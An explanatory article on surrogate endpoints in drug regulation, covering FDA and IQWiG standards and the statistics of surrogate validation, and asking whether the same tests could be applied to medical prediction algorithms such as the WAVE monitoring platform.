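# Surrogate endpoints in drug approval, and whether the same tests can govern medical algorithms

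## What a surrogate endpoint is, and why algorithms are compared to drugs

A surrogate endpoint is a measurement that a drug regulator accepts in place of direct evidence that a medicine helps patients. For example, people take blood pressure drugs to avoid strokes, but a company can get a new one approved by showing only that it lowers blood pressure, because many earlier trials of many different drugs found that lowering blood pressure prevents strokes. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved 45 percent of new drugs based on a surrogate endpoint between 2010 and 2012, according to its *Surrogate Endpoint Resources for Drug and Biologic Development*.

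Medical algorithms are software that predicts, detects or recommends something in patient care, such as a program that marks a suspected stroke on a brain scan or one that warns a nurse that a patient is about to deteriorate. They raise a similar problem because their makers usually test how accurate they are but seldom test whether patients do better once a hospital uses them. In 2019, three researchers proposed that the FDA deal with this by applying its method for drugs.

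### Endpoints, biomarkers and surrogates

An endpoint is whatever a trial measures to decide whether a treatment worked. US regulators take their vocabulary from the *BEST (Biomarkers, EndpointS, and other Tools) Resource* (2016), a glossary maintained by the Biomarker Working Group of the FDA and the National Institutes of Health. A clinical endpoint directly measures how a patient feels, functions or survives, such as whether the patient has a stroke. A biomarker, such as a thermometer reading, indicates some process in the body and by definition does not measure how a patient feels, functions or survives. A surrogate endpoint, nearly always a biomarker, is a measure that a trial uses in place of the clinical endpoint, as when systolic blood pressure (the higher of the two numbers in a reading) substitutes for stroke.

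An intermediate clinical endpoint, which is easy to mistake for a surrogate, measures a real benefit to the patient that appears earlier than an effect on death or irreversible harm. The working group's example is exercise tolerance in heart failure. Being able to walk further benefits a patient even if the treatment does not lengthen life, whereas lower blood pressure, a surrogate, benefits a patient only if it prevents harm such as a stroke.

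Trials use surrogates mostly because they need fewer patients and less time. Suppose that 2 percent of patients in a trial would have a stroke within three years, and that a new drug cuts this to 1.5 percent. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference at the usual level of statistical significance, the company must follow about 10,800 patients in each arm for three years. Now suppose the same drug lowers systolic blood pressure by 5 points, and that patients typically differ from one another by about 15. A trial could detect that effect in weeks with about 140 patients per arm. The gap widens as medicine moves into prevention and early disease, where trials of clinical outcomes can need decades of follow-up and impractically large populations, according to *Rethinking Endpoints in Clinical Research Beyond Mortality*, an account of an October 2025 meeting that the Duke Clinical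 Research Institute (DCRI) held with companies and regulators. The FDA also allows surrogates where it would be unethical to wait for the clinical outcome.

A trial that measures blood pressure in 280 people doesn't by itself show whether a drug prevents strokes. That conclusion depends on earlier evidence connecting blood pressure to strokes, so the FDA sorts surrogates by how much of this kind of evidence they have. A candidate surrogate is still under study. A reasonably likely surrogate has a strong rationale, from biology or from the pattern of disease in populations, but too little trial data to confirm that it predicts clinical benefit. A validated surrogate has a clear mechanism and strong clinical data showing that an effect on the surrogate predicts a specific clinical benefit.

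The statute uses much the same language. The FDA's *Table of Surrogate Endpoints That Were the Basis of Drug Approval* quotes the wording, under which a surrogate either "is known to predict clinical benefit" or "is reasonably likely to predict" it. For traditional approval, the ordinary route, a company must show clinical benefit either directly or through a validated surrogate, meaning one known to predict it. For a serious condition, the FDA can instead grant accelerated approval based on a reasonably likely surrogate or an intermediate clinical endpoint, but a confirmatory trial must then verify the benefit.

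Either way, the acceptance covers a stated context of use (the disease, the patients, the type of treatment and the purpose) and does not automatically extend to another. The FDA-NIH Biomarker Working Group says a reasonably likely surrogate could "potentially" support the approval or clearance of a device as well as a drug. Most medical algorithms are legally classed as devices.

### What accuracy measures

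Accuracy is a different kind of quantity from blood pressure. In a hypothetical example, a hospital runs a warning algorithm that gives each of ten patients a risk score from 0 to 100. The hospital then checks its records to see who deteriorated.

| What happened | Risk scores |
|---|---|
| Deteriorated (4 patients) | 90, 80, 60, 30 |
| Stayed stable (6 patients) | 70, 50, 40, 35, 20, 10 |

If the alarm goes off at scores above 55, it flags three of the four patients who deteriorated, so the algorithm's sensitivity, the share of true cases it flags, is 75 percent. It doesn't flag five of the six stable patients, so its specificity, the share of non-cases it leaves unflagged, is 83 percent. Lowering the threshold to 25 raises sensitivity to 100 percent, but the alarm then goes off for four of the six stable patients and specificity drops to 33 percent.

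The AUC, short for "area under the curve", is the chance that the algorithm scores a random true case above a random non-case. It does not depend on the hospital's alarm threshold. Four cases and six non-cases make 24 pairs. The cases that scored 90 and 80 each outrank all six non-cases, the one that scored 60 outranks five, and the one that scored 30 outranks two. That puts 19 of the 24 pairs in the right order, for an AUC of 0.79. Guessing would give 0.5, and a perfect algorithm would give 1.

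The hospital could calculate all three figures from old records, without a single nurse ever seeing an alert. The figures stand in for patient benefit only if staff notice the alert, do something they would not have done anyway, and that action helps. Schuler, Bhardwaj and Liu (2020) showed formally, in *Performance metrics for intervention-triggering prediction models do not reflect an expected reduction*, that when a model's predictions decide who gets an intervention, standard metrics computed from past data are related to the reduction in bad outcomes only under certain assumptions. The relation is even more complicated when the model issues predictions repeatedly during a hospital stay.

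The FDA-NIH Biomarker Working Group distinguishes clinical validation from clinical utility. Clinical validation establishes that a test acceptably identifies or predicts what it is supposed to, and an AUC is evidence of this kind. Clinical utility is the further conclusion that using the test will improve health on balance, or at least provide useful information for care.

Algorithms also differ from drugs in what is measured. A drug trial can measure the change in a patient's blood pressure, but an AUC describes how an algorithm performs across a group of people, so it is closer to the accuracy of the blood pressure cuff than to the drop in blood pressure. A trial of an algorithm can still have a surrogate in the ordinary drug sense if it measures something in patients that might change when the hospital starts using the software. The best-known example in the 2019 proposal was a surrogate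 of this kind.

### The 2019 proposal

Ravi Parikh, then a cancer-medicine fellow at the University of Pennsylvania, published the proposal in *Science* in February 2019 with Amol Navathe, also at Pennsylvania, and Ziad Obermeyer of the University of California, Berkeley. They argued that the FDA had set a low barrier to entry for new algorithms, and that there was little prospective evidence (gathered by following patients forward, as a trial does) that predictive software improved care. They wanted algorithms to meet accepted standards of clinical benefit, as drugs do, and the FDA to validate any surrogate used to evaluate an algorithm, as it does for drugs.

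They set out five standards. Pieced together from Axios' *Scientists call for rules on evaluating predictive AI in medicine* (2019) and from Parikh's own explanations in Health Data Management's *Lack of AI regulatory, clinical standards pose potential risks*, the standards are these:

1. Meaningful endpoints. An algorithm should show a clinical benefit and not just a statistical one, on outcomes such as overall survival or on clinically relevant measures such as the number of misdiagnoses.
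2. Appropriate benchmarks. Its makers should compare it with the existing standard of care, which for predictions usually means the judgement of clinicians.
3. Generalisability. It should work across hospitals, so its makers need to specify the input data exactly and train it on broadly representative populations. "Would you take a drug if it was only studied in one hospital?" Parikh asked.
4. Specified interventions. There should be some guidance on what staff are to do with a prediction once they have it.
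5. Audits. Checks should continue after clearance, much as the FDA's Sentinel system monitors products already on the market, because an algorithm's performance can change over time and because a bias against some group of patients may only show up in wide use.

The fourth standard has no real counterpart for a pill, because a pill takes effect once the patient swallows it, while a prediction has no effect until someone acts on it. Parikh observed that in many prospective studies the intervention contributed more to the benefit than the algorithm's prediction did.

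The standard on endpoints is looser than it first looks. Parikh said that the measure need not be overall survival and that even time to diagnosis would be welcome. But earlier diagnosis and fewer misdiagnoses do not directly measure how patients feel, function or survive, so by the regulators' definitions each is at best another surrogate that somebody would have to validate. The same is true of the case that the three held up as a good benchmark, the FDA's authorisation of Viz.ai, software that picked out strokes on CT scans faster than specialist radiologists. Speed very probably matters in stroke, but it does not measure the patient's recovery. Eric Topol, the cardiologist who directs the Scripps Research Translational Institute and who had no part in the proposal, told Axios that an algorithm does not necessarily help people and "can actually have no benefit."

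### The WAVE platform

The proposal's example of the problem was the WAVE Clinical Platform, which the Florida company Excel Medical sells to hospitals. WAVE gathers readings from bedside monitors and other systems and shows them to staff on their phones, tablets and desktops. It predicts crises with an index from another company, OBS Medical, which combines five vital signs (heart rate, oxygen saturation, blood pressure, skin temperature and breathing rate) into one number. A slight fall in breathing rate might not set off an ordinary monitor, but the same fall with a spike in blood pressure would count as an early warning. Gizmodo reported at the time that each patient got a rating from one to five and that staff received an alert at three or above. WAVE's selling point was about six hours' notice of a crisis.

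Researchers had tried the index at the University of Pittsburgh Medical Center on a step-down unit, a ward for patients who need closer monitoring than usual but not intensive care. They measured clinical instability, meaning episodes in which a patient's heart and breathing measurements crossed set limits. After nurses began getting alerts, the average duration of instability per admission fell, but several other instability measures did not differ significantly.

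This is a surrogate, since a patient can cross a limit for some minutes without harm. It is also an awkward one, because the index and the outcome are based on the same vital signs. Software that monitors heart rate and breathing, and prompts a nurse to correct them, will tend to do well on a measure made of heart rate and breathing, but that would not show that fewer patients die or end up in intensive care.

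Black (2018), in *Predictive Patient Surveillance System Receives FDA Clearance*, also reported six unexpected deaths in the Pittsburgh control group and none in the group with the system, and wrote that the FDA had factored the studies into its decision. Death is a clinical endpoint, so this result would count for more than any instability score. But the research compared successive phases on a hospital unit, and with so few deaths, a change in staffing or patient mix could account for much of the difference.

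The FDA does not seem to have relied on either result. The summary published with its clearance letter of 4 January 2018 describes WAVE as software to route, store and display data. The agency granted 510(k) clearance, which allows a device onto the market if it is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. In this case, that was a data-display system from Covidien. Under clinical performance, the summary reads "Not Applicable. Clinical evidence was not necessary to show substantial equivalence." This formal record deserves more trust than a trade report written on the day of the company's announcement. In January 2026 the FDA (2026) cleared version 2.0 of WAVE, which now belongs to Baxter Healthcare, based on non-clinical tests and a comparison with the 2018 version.

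WAVE therefore illustrates a somewhat different problem from the one it is usually cited for. The FDA asked for no endpoint measured in patients, so the problem was not that it accepted a weak surrogate. Demanding better validation would not help until the agency asks for such an endpoint.

### How the idea spread, and what it assumes

Choudhury, Asan and Mansouri (2019) repeated much of the proposal almost word for word in *Role of Artificial Intelligence, Clinicians & Policymakers in Clinical Decision Making*, including the call for the FDA to test surrogate endpoints for algorithms as it does for drugs. They called AUC and classification accuracy abstract measures that neither clinicians nor patients easily understand. Their list also has five items, but it replaces specified interventions with a requirement that doctors be able to interpret and scrutinise the system. They offered no new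 evidence that the method would work. *Premarket assessment*, by the AI Now Institute, a policy research group, presents the FDA's endpoints, including surrogates, as a model for overseeing AI in general.

Drug regulators may not validate surrogates as rigorously as all of these proposals assume. Joshua Wallach, who studied the evidence behind surrogates for chronic diseases, told Regulatory Focus, a trade publication, that there is "currently no gold standard" and that the FDA could make its criteria clearer. Participants in a think tank that DCRI (2026) convened found that the path from a "reasonably likely" surrogate to a "validated" one remains uncertain for both companies and regulators.

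The other question is whether the method would work on software, however well regulators apply it. A drug is the same molecule in the trial and in the pharmacy, but an algorithm can change with an update, and its inputs differ from one hospital's records to the next. Most of the data it learns from are the result of decisions clinicians had already made, as Navathe pointed out to Axios. Blood pressure became an accepted surrogate for stroke through many trials of different drugs that measured both. For accuracy to be accepted in the same way, hospitals would have to run trials of many algorithms and record what happened to the patients in each.

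## Statistical tests of whether a surrogate predicts benefit

People with lower blood pressure have fewer strokes, but a regulator needs to know whether a drug that lowers blood pressure will prevent strokes, and roughly how many. The individual-level association is how closely a marker and the clinical outcome are related across patients. The trial-level association is how well a treatment's effect on the marker predicts its effect on the clinical outcome across many trials. A marker can have a strong individual-level association and almost no trial-level association.

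Some breast cancer patients take drugs before surgery. If the pathologist then finds no invasive cancer in the removed tissue, the patient has had a pathological complete response. *Surrogacy Beyond Prognosis* (Buyse, Saad and colleagues, 2022) discusses a pooled analysis of 12 randomised trials with 11,955 patients treated this way. Patients with a complete response had their cancer return or worsen, or died, at less than half the rate of the other patients (hazard ratio 0.44). But the treatments that produced more complete responses were not, in general, the ones that did more to prevent these events. Across trials, the treatments' effects on complete response accounted for only 3 percent of the variation in their effects on these events (trial-level R² 0.03, 95 percent confidence interval 0 to 0.25).

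Some researchers objected that there were only 12 trials, that the trials mixed several types of breast cancer, and that they compared very different treatments. These are fair complaints, and the marker may work better within one type. But the complaints don't justify accepting the marker based on the patient-level result alone, as some of the critics proposed.

### How a good predictor fails as a surrogate

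A treatment can affect survival without acting through the marker. If a higher dose of a drug clears more tumours and also causes more fatal side effects, the marker will improve with the dose but survival may not.

Patients also differ in ways that affect both the marker and survival. A woman with a small tumour that has not spread is more likely to have a complete response and more likely to be alive in ten years, whichever drug she takes. Such differences can produce a correlation between the marker and survival even if a drug's effect on one is unrelated to its effect on the other. Researchers can adjust only for the risk factors they have measured.

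Finally, doctors react to the marker. If a patient still has cancer at surgery, her doctors may give her more aggressive treatment afterwards, and if that works, the trial arm with fewer complete responses catches up in survival. Buyse, Saad and colleagues consider this arguably the most important explanation, since it can hide the trial-level association even when the marker does cause longer survival. It especially affects markers that doctors check repeatedly, such as residual disease in myeloma and other blood cancers.

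In the most extreme case, the surrogate paradox, a treatment improves the marker and a better marker improves the outcome, yet the treatment makes the outcome worse. Suppose a drug raises a marker by 1 unit in 60 percent of patients and lowers it by 1 unit in the other 40 percent. Each unit of the marker adds 1 point of health in the larger group and 3 points in the smaller one. If the drug affects health only through the marker, it raises the average marker by 0.2 units but lowers average health by 0.6 points.

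| Patients | Change in marker | Worth of each unit | Change in health |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 percent | +1 | 1 | +1 |
| 40 percent | −1 | 3 | −3 |
| Average of all | +0.2 | | −0.6 |

The average change in the marker is 0.6 − 0.4 = +0.2, and the average change in health is 0.6 − 1.2 = −0.6. A trial that measured only the marker would look successful. Another drug might raise the marker by 0.2 in every patient, which would improve health by 0.36 on average. Both drugs have the same average effect on the marker, so that average can't be used to distinguish the helpful drug from the harmful one.

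The paradox arises only under fairly special conditions. The drug must either move the marker in different directions in different patients or do harm by some other route. But some drugs, including two that suppressed irregular heartbeats, have harmed patients while improving a marker.

### Prentice's criteria

*Surrogate endpoints in clinical trials* (Prentice, 1989) proposed the first formal test. It defined a marker as a surrogate only if testing whether a treatment affects the marker is also a valid way to test whether the treatment affects the true outcome. A marker can meet this definition for some treatments and not others. Prentice wrote that blood pressure readings might be a surrogate for heart disease when comparing blood pressure drugs, but probably not when comparing drugs that lower cholesterol.

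Checking this definition directly would take a large number of trials, so statisticians work with four conditions instead:

1. The treatment affects the surrogate.
2. The treatment affects the true outcome.
3. The surrogate is related to the true outcome.
4. Among patients with the same value of the surrogate, knowing which treatment they received adds nothing to a prediction of the true outcome.

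In symbols, the last condition is f(T | S, Z) = f(T | S), where T is the true outcome, S the surrogate, Z the treatment, and f(T | S) the distribution of outcomes among patients with a given value of the surrogate. It means that the surrogate must capture the treatment's whole effect on the true outcome.

Prentice's main example shows how demanding this is. Researchers wanted to know sooner whether mammography programmes save lives, and proposed counting diagnoses of advanced breast cancer instead of deaths. For that to work, screening must make no difference to the rate of death from breast cancer among women with an advanced diagnosis, or among women without one. The researchers therefore have to define "advanced" broadly enough that the cancers they leave out are nearly harmless, but narrowly enough that screening makes no further difference to women with the cancers they include.

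Hardly any marker meets all four conditions, partly because the treatment must have a demonstrated effect on the true outcome, and a company wants a surrogate precisely when it lacks that evidence. Buyse, Molenberghs and colleagues (2000), in *The validation of surrogate endpoints in meta-analyses of randomized experiments*, applied the conditions to two large trials that compared chemotherapy combinations for advanced ovarian cancer. They used time to progression, meaning the time until the cancer worsened or killed the patient, as a surrogate for survival. Among patients on the same treatment, the two measures had a correlation of 0.94. The surrogate still failed because the treatment's effect on survival just missed statistical significance, with a p-value of 0.079.

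The condition about equal outcomes also requires researchers to prove that the treatment has no effect on the outcome after adjusting for the surrogate. In practice, they check whether the adjusted effect stops being statistically significant. A small trial can pass this check merely because it has too few patients to detect a remaining effect. It is also biologically implausible that one marker would capture everything a drug does.

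### The proportion of the effect explained

In 1992 Freedman and colleagues suggested measuring how much of a treatment's effect passes through the surrogate, so that a marker would no longer have to account for all of it. They estimated the treatment's effect on the true outcome twice, once as it stands (β) and once after adjusting for the surrogate (βs). The proportion explained is

PE = 1 − βs / β

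If the effect disappears after adjustment, the proportion is 1. If adjustment changes nothing, it is 0.

In the ovarian cancer trials, the estimated treatment effect on survival was β = 0.149 before adjusting for time to progression and βs = −0.051 after. The proportion explained was therefore 1 + 0.051/0.149 = 1.34, although a true proportion can't exceed 1. The same team also analyzed a trial of interferon for age-related macular degeneration, which gradually destroys vision, using the change in a patient's eyesight after six months as a surrogate for the change after a year. The proportion explained was 0.61, with a confidence interval from −0.19 to 1.41, which includes both 0 (a useless surrogate) and 1 (a perfect one).

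The trouble comes from dividing by the treatment's effect on the true outcome, which is usually small or uncertain when people are looking for a surrogate. If β in the ovarian trials had been half as large and βs the same, the proportion would have been 1.68. The calculation also assumes that the surrogate has the same relationship to the outcome on both treatments. Adding two smaller ovarian trials to the data revealed a significant difference in that relationship, which means there is no single proportion to report. *Tutorial for Surrogate Endpoint Validation Using Joint modeling and Mediation Analysis* (Le Coent, Legrand and Rondeau, 2025) adds that the adjustment can itself bias the result. Patients who reach the same marker value on two different drugs may differ in other ways that affect survival.

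Buyse and Molenberghs, two of the statisticians in the ovarian work, had already proposed reporting two numbers instead of the proportion. One was the correlation between surrogate and outcome among patients on the same treatment. The other was the relative effect, the treatment's effect on the outcome divided by its effect on the surrogate, which was 0.65 for the ovarian trials. A company could multiply a new drug's effect on progression by 0.65 to predict its effect on survival. But this assumes the ratio is the same for other treatments, which a single pair of effects can't show.

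### The two-level method

Researchers need the results of many trials to test whether a surrogate predicts benefit. The method that Buyse, Molenberghs and colleagues published in 2000 works at two levels and has become an accepted approach when researchers have individual patients' data from several randomised trials.

The first level describes patients within a trial. For patient j in trial i, let Z be 1 for the new treatment and 0 for the control. Then

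Sᵢⱼ = μᵢ + αᵢZᵢⱼ + εᵢⱼ

Tᵢⱼ = νᵢ + βᵢZᵢⱼ + ηᵢⱼ

Here μᵢ and νᵢ are the averages of the surrogate and the true outcome among control patients in that trial. The treatment's effect on the surrogate is αᵢ and its effect on the outcome is βᵢ. The terms εᵢⱼ and ηᵢⱼ are the differences between this patient's values and the averages for his or her group.

The second level describes how the effects vary between trials:

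αᵢ = α + aᵢ

βᵢ = β + bᵢ

The average effects over all trials are α and β, and aᵢ and bᵢ are trial i's departures from them. (The control averages vary between trials too, and the full version of the method also uses them for prediction.) Each level has its own R²:

R²(individual) = cov(ε, η)² / [var(ε) × var(η)]

R²(trial) = cov(a, b)² / [var(a) × var(b)]

The individual-level R² is close to 1 if patients who do better than their group on the surrogate also do better on the outcome, by a predictable amount. The trial-level R² is close to 1 if trials with an unusually large effect on the surrogate also have an unusually large effect on the outcome, again by a predictable amount. Only the trial-level figure bears on whether a regulator can trust the surrogate for the next drug. Suppose a new trial finds an effect α₀ on the surrogate. The predicted effect on the outcome is

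β + [cov(a, b) / var(a)] × (α₀ − α)

and the variance left over is var(b) × [1 − R²(trial)]. With an R² of 0.5, half of the variance between trials remains unexplained, however many patients the new trial enrols.

For ovarian cancer, the trial-level R² was 0.94 and the individual-level R² was 0.89, and the researchers concluded that time to progression could replace survival. In one of the smaller trials, the effect on time to progression was 0.25 on a logarithmic scale. The method predicted an effect on survival of 0.17, and the observed effect was 0.14. For eyesight in macular degeneration, the trial-level R² was 0.69 and the individual-level R² was 0.48. The researchers considered these too low for the six-month result on an eye test to be a reliable surrogate for the twelve-month result on the same test.

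The ovarian figure is weaker evidence than it looks. Four trials were too few for the method, so the analysis treated each hospital in the two larger trials as a separate trial, which gave 50 units. All of those hospitals compared the same two drug combinations, so a high R² among them is some evidence about that comparison but very little about a new drug that works differently. Time to progression also counts deaths from the cancer, so it agrees with survival partly by definition. Using it would have saved only a modest amount of time, because most of these patients died within a year of progression.

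The method also needs treatments that differ in how well they work. In the same team's simulations where treatment effects varied little, the standard fitting procedure reached an answer in 98 percent of runs with 50 trials but in only 44 percent with ten.

The evidence is stronger in HER2-positive early breast cancer, where researchers pooled eight trials with 21,480 patients to test disease-free survival (the time until the cancer returns or the patient dies) as a surrogate for overall survival. The individual-level correlation was 0.90 and the trial-level R² was 0.85 (0.67 to 1.00), after they excluded one outlying trial. A fifth of patients had a recurrence or died within about 6 years, but it took about 13 years for a fifth to die, so using the surrogate could roughly halve the length of a trial.

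### Predicting survival for a new drug

A simpler form of the trial-level analysis needs only the published results of each trial. *Bayesian hierarchical meta-analytic methods for modeling surrogate relationships* (Papanikos, Thompson and colleagues, 2020) describes the standard model, in which a treatment's effect on the outcome is a straight-line function of its effect on the surrogate, with some scatter around the line. Ideally, the slope is not zero, there is no scatter, and the line passes through zero, so that a treatment with no effect on the surrogate has no effect on the outcome.

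An invented example shows how a regulator could use such a line. Suppose that past trials of drugs for some cancer fit

log HR(survival) = 0.02 + 0.5 × log HR(progression)

with a 95 percent prediction margin of ±0.20. HR is the hazard ratio, so values below 1 favour the new drug, and its logarithm is zero when the drug has no effect. A new drug has a progression hazard ratio of 0.70, which means that patients progress at a 30 percent lower rate. The logarithm of 0.70 is −0.357, so the predicted value for survival is 0.02 − 0.178 = −0.158, a hazard ratio of 0.85.

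The drug looks useful, but the margin runs from −0.358 to +0.042 on the log scale (hazard ratios of 0.70 to 1.04), so the evidence is compatible with anything from a 30 percent reduction in the death rate to a slight increase.

How large would the effect on progression have to be before the whole margin fell on the side of benefit? That smallest effect is the surrogate threshold effect, which Burzykowski and Buyse introduced in 2006. In the example, it is the point where the upper limit is exactly zero:

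0.02 + 0.5x + 0.20 = 0

This gives x = −0.44, a hazard ratio of about 0.64. A drug has to cut the rate of progression by about 36 percent before anyone can predict with confidence that it prolongs life, so the drug that cut it by 30 percent does not meet the threshold. With a margin of ±0.10, the threshold would be a hazard ratio of 0.79, and the same drug would meet it.

Unlike R², the threshold expresses a surrogate's strength in terms that a company can use to plan a trial. It also shows that a mediocre surrogate can still be informative if a drug's effect on it is large enough.

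### Causal approaches

Statisticians have also tried to trace how a treatment's effect reaches the outcome, and Weir and Taylor (2022) review these methods in *Informed decision-making*. One of them is principal stratification, which Frangakis and Rubin proposed in 2002. It assumes that every patient has two possible marker values, one under each treatment. Researchers group patients who have the same pair of values. The marker is a principal surrogate if the treatment makes no difference to the outcome among patients whose marker would be the same under either treatment.

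Each patient receives only one of the treatments, so researchers never see both values and must rely on assumptions to decide who belongs in which group. The condition also doesn't exclude the surrogate paradox. The harmful drug in the table above meets the condition because it changes the marker in every patient, which leaves nobody in whom the condition could fail.

Mediation analysis splits a treatment's effect into an indirect part, which passes through the surrogate, and a direct part, which does not. It is a more careful version of the proportion explained, and it avoids the bias from simple adjustment if researchers have measured everything that influences both the surrogate and the outcome, which they can't verify. It also usually relies on a single trial, though Le Coent and colleagues have built software that combines mediation analysis with the two-level method. *SurroPilot* (Li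 and Wei, 2026) applies mediation analysis separately to subgroups of patients, because a marker may be a good surrogate in one group and a poor one in another, which is the kind of difference that produces the paradox.

According to Weir and Taylor, causal methods have been adopted mainly in vaccine research, while cancer researchers mostly use trial-level associations. Researchers can use these associations to predict benefit without knowing a drug's mechanism, but there is little reason to trust them for a drug whose mechanism is new.

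### Thresholds in practice

None of these methods includes a threshold for accepting a surrogate. Germany's Institute for Quality and Efficiency in Health Care (IQWiG), which assesses the benefit of treatments for the body that decides what public health insurance covers, is unusual in having published thresholds. Its *Surrogatendpunkte in der Onkologie* (2011) applies them to R, the correlation between the treatment effects, not to R².

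| 95 percent confidence interval for R | Verdict on the surrogate | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Lower limit at least 0.85 | Valid | An effect on the surrogate counts as evidence of an effect on the outcome |
| Upper limit at most 0.70 | Not valid | An effect on the surrogate supports no conclusion |
| Anything else | Unclear | Compare the effect with the surrogate threshold effect |

These verdicts hold only if the validation study is highly reliable. IQWiG checks, for example, whether researchers gathered the trials systematically and kept to one disease and one kind of treatment. A less reliable study supports a weaker conclusion, and a poor study supports none.

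When the verdict is unclear, the new drug's whole confidence interval has to fall below the threshold. Suppose the threshold is 0.64, as in the invented example, and a drug has a progression hazard ratio of 0.55 with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.45 to 0.67. Because the interval extends above 0.64, the result doesn't qualify as "proof" of a survival benefit, IQWiG's highest grade of certainty. The 80 percent interval, from about 0.48 to 0.63, is entirely below the threshold, so IQWiG could still find an "indication" of a benefit.

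IQWiG tested its approach on 15 publications about colon cancer and 6 about breast cancer. None consistently met the recognised quality criteria. Only disease-free survival in early colon cancer showed a high correlation, and IQWiG still declined to call it proven because both supporting studies had low reliability. Kemp and Prasad (2017), in *Surrogate endpoints in oncology*, call the same measure well validated, citing an R² of 0.9 across 15 trials. They and IQWiG agree that the correlation is high but disagree about how far to trust the way researchers combined the evidence.

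The institute's position has changed little since. IQWiG's *General Methods* (2025) describes most surrogates as unreliable, gives priority to the correlation between treatment effects, and keeps the threshold effect as the fallback. It also acknowledges that there is no generally accepted criterion for demonstrating validity.

Kemp and Prasad call the thresholds arbitrary but useful, and point out that an R of 0.70 is weaker than it sounds, because the surrogate then accounts for less than half of the variation in survival (R² = 0.49). They cite a systematic review of 65 pairings of a surrogate with survival in cancer, in which 52 percent had an R of 0.70 or less and only 23 percent reached 0.85. That review was more lenient than IQWiG, because it used the best estimate of R and ignored the confidence interval.

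Only 5 of 36 validation studies attempted an exhaustive search for trials, and those five could extract data from just 352 of the 684 relevant trials. Nobody knows whether including the missing trials would raise or lower the correlations.

Their complaint about threshold effects is less convincing. They argue that researchers try many gains, such as 3 or 5 months without progression, until one happens to correlate strongly with survival. That would be a serious flaw, but the threshold in Burzykowski and Buyse's method is the point where one prediction limit crosses zero, so finding it involves no such search.

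In *Evaluation of surrogate validation approaches accepted in German health technology assessment*, Buch and Schönstein (2025) find that the German standards are nearly impossible to meet early in a drug's life. They simulated sets of trials in which the surrogate and the outcome had a correlation of 0.85. With five trials of 1,000 patients each, and hazard ratios of 0.7 on both measures, the threshold method succeeded at the level of proof only about 40 percent of the time. The correlation method did worse in every scenario. Buch and Schönstein work for the drug company Boehringer Ingelheim, which would gain from looser rules. Their set-up also guarantees some of the result, because when the true correlation is 0.85, the confidence interval will seldom lie entirely above 0.85.

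Their main point still holds. By the usual approximation, with each trial as one data point, the observed R would have to be about 0.99 with five trials, or about 0.94 with twenty, for the lower confidence limit to reach 0.85. Meeting a high threshold on the confidence limit therefore depends mostly on having many trials.

Without an agreed threshold, researchers judge surrogates leniently. *Progression-free survival as a surrogate for overall survival in oncology trials*, a methodological review, found that 47 of the validation studies it examined (52 percent) declared the surrogate valid. Only 24 of these reported a trial-level R² of at least 0.6, and 15 gave no quantitative argument.

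### Progression-free survival in colorectal and breast cancer

Progression-free survival is the time until a tumour grows past a set limit or the patient dies. It shows why a regulator can't accept a single surrogate for all cancers.

Progression-free survival once looked like an almost perfect surrogate for overall survival in advanced colorectal cancer. An analysis of 10 trials with 1,744 patients, from a time when the only treatments available after progression were based on fluorouracil, found a trial-level R² of 0.98 (0.88 to 1.00). A later analysis of 22 trials with 16,762 patients found 0.46 (0.24 to 0.68). Buyse, Saad and colleagues, who report both figures, suggest that the growing number of effective treatments after progression can weaken the relationship. Patients whose cancer progresses sooner on one drug can now live as long as other patients by switching to another.

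Taking square roots puts these results on IQWiG's scale. The earlier analysis has a lower limit of 0.94 for R, well above 0.85. The later one has an interval from 0.49 to 0.82, which leaves the surrogate's validity unclear. The same measure in the same disease therefore went from apparently valid to doubtful without a change in its definition. *Proxy Praxis* (2025), from the Institute for Progress, still describes progression-free survival as highly predictive in advanced colorectal cancer, which fits the earlier analysis much better than the later one. *A framework to evaluate surrogate endpoints at the trial level*, a review of 18 articles on colorectal cancer, found a median R² of 0.55 for progression-free survival in metastatic disease and 0.92 for disease-free survival in earlier-stage disease.

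Progression-free survival has done worse in breast cancer, where the Institute for Progress says it shows little validity. Adding bevacizumab to the chemotherapy drug paclitaxel lengthened progression-free survival by 5.9 months in metastatic HER2-negative breast cancer, but Kemp and Prasad report that later studies found no gain in survival or quality of life, and considerably more toxicity. In the BOLERO-2 trial, everolimus lengthened progression-free survival by 6.5 months in advanced hormone-sensitive breast cancer but did not improve overall survival.

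A trial may find no significant survival gain even when a drug extends life by a few months, because some patients live for years after progression and chance variation over those years can hide the gain. But Kemp and Prasad think the way the trial measured progression may instead explain the everolimus result. The drug is toxic, and patients who stop treatment early because of side effects can drop out of the count before anyone records their progression. If these tend to be the sickest patients, the ones who remain make the drug look better than it is. Kemp and Prasad found that the benefit in progression-free survival could disappear under different assumptions about the missing patients. A surrogate can thus fail because a trial measures it badly, even if the underlying biology is sound.

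How well a surrogate predicts benefit depends on the type of drug as well as the type of cancer. Papanikos and colleagues note that the strong colorectal result came from trials of chemotherapy alone, and that the relationship weakened when researchers included newer drugs aimed at specific molecules. They therefore recommend estimating the relationship for each class of drug, but with only a few trials per class, the estimates become very uncertain. Their model therefore also uses data from the other classes, giving those data more weight when the classes appear more similar. If a new class behaves differently, too much weight on the other data will pull its estimate towards those of the older drugs.

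## How the FDA decides to accept a surrogate

FDA reviewers judge each surrogate for a particular disease and type of drug, under a statute that sets two standards but no numerical thresholds. Unlike IQWiG, the FDA does not publish a correlation that a surrogate has to reach. When researchers used such thresholds to judge a new endpoint in myeloma, a blood cancer, the FDA (2024) pointed out that they were "not established anywhere in FDA guidance."

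### The legal standards

Under the statute, a surrogate must be "known to predict" clinical benefit for traditional approval and "reasonably likely to predict" it for accelerated approval. These standards can apply to almost any kind of marker. The definition above the FDA's public table of surrogates covers any "laboratory measurement, radiographic image, physical sign, or other measure" that does not directly measure clinical benefit. Once a surrogate meets the "known to predict" standard, the law doesn't require a trial of the clinical outcome. The evidence for that standard usually includes a pooled analysis of individual patients' data from several trials.

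For the lower standard, the FDA considers whether it is biologically plausible that the surrogate predicts the benefit, and what evidence supports the connection. The company must also show that the disease is serious and that the drug has an advantage over available treatments. The FDA has not specified how much evidence makes a surrogate reasonably likely to predict the benefit. In its briefing document for the myeloma endpoint, the agency says only that it "considers all relevant evidence."

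### What a company brings, and whom it meets

A company usually starts by explaining how the disease produces the marker and how the marker leads to harm. It adds epidemiological evidence on whether people with worse marker values have worse outcomes, and then results from trials that measured both the marker and the outcome. The FDA can accept a reasonably likely surrogate based mostly on the first two kinds of evidence, while a candidate surrogate can't support an approval.

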